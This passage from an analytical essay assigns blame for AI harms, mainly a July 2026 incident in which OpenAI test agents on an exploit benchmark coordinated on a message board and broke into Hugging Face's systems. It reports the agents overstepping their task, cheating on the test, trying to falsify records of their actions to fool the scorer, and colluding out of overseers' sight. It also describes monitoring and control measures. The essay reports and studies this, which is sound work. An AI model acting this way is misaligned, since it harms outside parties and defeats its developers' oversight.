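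The nurse faces the opposite danger. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about fatal accidents in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the human more. By analogy, jurors might blame the nurse for not catching the 48 more readily than they blame the assistant for writing it, and forget the people responsible for the assistant.

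A court could reduce both dangers by having jurors judge the fault of the developer, the hospital and the nurse separately before dividing the damages. Jurors should not assign the assistant a share, because it can't pay and its share would reduce the patient's compensation.

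## One incident judged step by step: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents seem to have had much more control than the dosing assistant, which could hardly help writing 48. Many of them wrote that they were going beyond their task. A judge who takes the same steps as before will reach a different verdict.

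### What happened

An agent here is one copy of a language model working on a task with software tools. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

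Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, mostly to share ways of cheating on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

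OpenAI's August 2026 technical report states that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Whether anything besides people is to blame

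The reasons for exempting the dosing assistant apply to these agents too. Nobody has shown that blame can affect them, and the main coordinators had stopped running more than a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

On List's account, the group of agents using the message board might bear some responsibility of its own, because it was so organised. Some agents assigned work to others, agents could veto one another's plans, and one took over a job when the agent in charge stopped responding. But unlike a company, the group had no money or reputation to lose, and OpenAI disabled the board on 20 July.

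The agents held one another to promises. One agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing the test, then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its commitment, and it apparently gave in. This resembles the practice that Fenoglio thinks commitment depends on, but it lasted only a few days and did not include Hugging Face or anyone else the agents harmed.

Neither investigation examined whether the models have interests or feelings, so nothing in the public record is a reason to lift the exemption. The judgment of OpenAI still depends partly on what the agents could have done.

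### Whether the agents could have held back

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But an agent with such a task might still have been able to stop trying, and only an inability to stop would excuse the attack.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join, but this doesn't show that refusing was easy, because most of them had probably stopped running or were not using the board at the time. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board around the time of the attack and had already used it for at least four hours, over 90% joined, so that group accounts for at most 53 of the 500. Wijk and colleagues describe only one outright refusal, by an agent that wrote that the activity was malicious and that it should avoid it.

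One refusal is weak evidence of ability, for the reason Smith gave about single successes. Cases of partial restraint are stronger evidence. One agent considered emailing a researcher to get access to a dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. A third wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks" (the investigators' paraphrase), though it continued with the rest of the attack. These agents recognised reasons against particular steps and acted on those reasons.

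The agents' failure rate alone doesn't justify a verdict of "could not". The dosing assistant, which also failed about 90% of the time, received that verdict partly because of tests with changed instructions. Nobody has published a similar test of the agents, such as rerunning the case with an explicit warning not to touch other companies' systems. The 533 agents were also reading the same messages and could see that others had joined, so they don't count as 533 independent trials.

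OpenAI built a new test after the incident, which is the closest thing to a rerun. It found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's released products. Such a drop would suggest that the model was already able to hold back and that ordinary instructions got it to do so.

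But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give the original rate or say which model it tested. It may have used a different model, because it shut down the research model within days of discovering the attack. It also changed the software and the instructions together, so the result can't show which change mattered.

The agents could perhaps have sought help, but none alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, others that they saw no way to do it, and none of these looked for one. It is unclear whether OpenAI had given them a usable way to report a problem. If it hadn't, OpenAI can be criticized for that.

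"Could but did not" is the most likely of the four verdicts. The main doubt is whether an impossible task and hundreds of cooperating peers together took away the specific ability to refuse. Testing that would require the original research model.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their transcripts that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In an early report in July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not even have considered this cheating, but the transcripts contradict the second claim.

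The first point is only partly right. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 aimed to get access to the program that scored them or information about it, and 89 aimed to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main goal for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main goal for about 30%. Twenty-one agents also wrote about helping their peers or the group.

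The agents already had what they needed for a passing score, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they wrongly believed that the scorer would also examine how they had got it, and they were trying to get around that check. For the same reason, many wanted to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents successfully tested this on a small scale. In almost all the cases the investigators found, the deception targeted an automated check. But some agents also sent Hugging Face malicious material with harmless-sounding descriptions, which might have misled its staff.

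The agents' stated motives are worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, they tried to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look at it. If so, they had less reason to lie in it. Second, their conduct fits what they wrote. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

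The percentages are less reliable. A reasoning trace can omit what influenced a model, and no human could read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

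A judge can be fairly confident that many agents recognised they were going beyond their task, because raw quotations from several runs support this. The number of agents that did is less certain, because it comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

### What outsiders could inspect

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the transcripts, the messages and free use of its models for the analysis. The investigators value the model use at about $400,000 and took no payment. At their request, OpenAI provided more transcripts and let them run the analysis faster, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth.

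OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI let them print only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say the report indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

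The most important limit was that the agreement excluded the questions of whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has argued that an independent investigation should establish both, which could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. Both investigations relied on what the agents wrote and did, not on the model's internal computations.

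Unlike the developer in the dosing case, OpenAI kept the crucial evidence, the research model, which it encrypted and locked away. Outsiders could still rerun the original tasks on it if OpenAI or a court allowed them to. Until then, it seems fair to presume against OpenAI where it relies on results that nobody else can check, such as the hundredfold improvement. There is no reason to extend this presumption to what OpenAI let outsiders examine.

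### What OpenAI knew and could have prevented

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, which makes it easier to decide whose conduct to examine. Its report gives this history:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents gained forbidden internet access | Around this time, an internal team noticed such access and the message board |
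| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashed a shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | It rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | It approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | It did not detect the attack |
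| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence of the attack | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

By 7 July, OpenAI had strong evidence that agents in these tests would leave their assigned environment and cooperate to do it. It could have foreseen an attack on some outside system, though not the details of this one. Hugging Face was not an entirely new target either, since agents in unrelated training runs in May had used its users' credentials without permission. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether anyone noticed that at the time.

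The answer to both of Hart's questions about negligence therefore seems to be yes. A reasonable company would have kept the tests switched off until it had dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaws. OpenAI could have done so, because it had already paused some tests that week. It also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and nobody outside the company has checked it. But the method was not new, because OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents in a similar way.

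It is harder to say which people were at fault. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Like the nurse, the on-call staff are easy to blame, but the report describes no rule that required them to stop the run or inform senior staff, and OpenAI is now writing such rules. The company is at fault for not having a rule, and perhaps so is whoever should have made one. The public record doesn't show who approved the restart or what they had read, which a judge would need to know before calling anyone reckless.

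Outside critics have reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, though no court has tested his office's claims. His office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed test environment for models it knew were dangerous, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures, as SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports.

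Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malicious intent is a good defense against a charge of deliberate hacking, but OpenAI could still have been careless.

Flaws in Hugging Face's software and in the service that OpenAI used also contributed to the breach, as did some users who had left their credentials on public websites. But none of these explains why OpenAI restarted the tests. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were involved.

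### How much the training excuses

The strongest case for a partial excuse starts with what OpenAI rewarded in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of the research model's training. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

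OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It then gave many copies impossible tasks and, in some cases, days to work on them. Agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board, where they found hundreds of others already cheating. A person with this history in this situation could reasonably ask for some leniency. In Brink and Nelkin's terms, both volitional competence and situational control might have been weaker than usual.

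The argument against excusing the agents is that they had little to lose by refusing. Nobody threatened them, and an agent that stayed out of the attack risked only failing a test that it often couldn't pass anyway. If an employer has paid a salesman bonuses for dishonest sales, that explains why he makes another, but it is a poor excuse if he knows the sale is dishonest and could walk away. By Morse's argument, the rewards likewise helped cause the agents' conduct but don't excuse it.

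On the present evidence, agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it are harder to excuse than the others. Reruns could change this by showing that even a clear prohibition hardly affected the research model. The agents are probably exempt from blame anyway, so the argument about training matters mostly for OpenAI, which chose the rewards.

OpenAI also has a partial excuse. It did not intend to reward break-ins, and it says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. It discovered much of the pattern only when it searched old transcripts after the attack. This is a reasonable excuse for the first incidents in May. It is much weaker after 27 June, when staff had traced an alert to the agents' behaviour, and the public record contains no good excuse for restarting the tests on 7 July. If the leaders had not heard about the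 message board, that may excuse them individually, but the company was responsible for making sure they heard.

All the evidence about training comes from OpenAI. Its charts show how the behaviour changed during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, but outsiders have not examined the data or established how much the training contributed to the attack.

### The response so far

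Once OpenAI had made the connection, it quickly restricted the models, in line with the quarantine principle. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, had shut down the research model and closely related models by 23 July, and stopped all training related to the model on 25 July. It missed one version, which it found on 29 July. But the events of 19 July suggest that quarantining one family of models is not enough. Agents based on a different internal model used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an OpenAI service. OpenAI therefore also had to clean up the environment, and it started rebuilding the affected systems.

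OpenAI's longer-term plan includes stronger isolation, training against unauthorised actions, and monitoring of agents' reasoning. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company also plans to specify who can stop a test, which directly addresses the failure of 27 June.

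Some of what the analysis recommends is still missing. OpenAI has not published tests showing that the new training prevents similar behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The plan also doesn't mention a way for agents to report an impossible task or another agent's misconduct. This would be easy to add, and tests could show whether agents use it. Most importantly, no independent party has investigated the training or the decision to restart.

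A later incident is an early test of the remedies. According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If that is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, when it took about a week, but OpenAI still needed an automatic way to stop a run. In August it had said it was working on one for evaluations.

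The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these were successful attacks, but the figures matter for judging what OpenAI could foresee, because a company that had lost control many times before July would have much less excuse for being surprised. It is unclear from published accounts of the lawsuit how many of the 80 came before the attack on Hugging Face.

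California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged danger to the public, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation the state proves. The court can rule on these claims without deciding whether the agents could have refused. But the lawsuit may uncover internal messages from late June and early July, which would help establish who knew about the message board when OpenAI restarted the tests.
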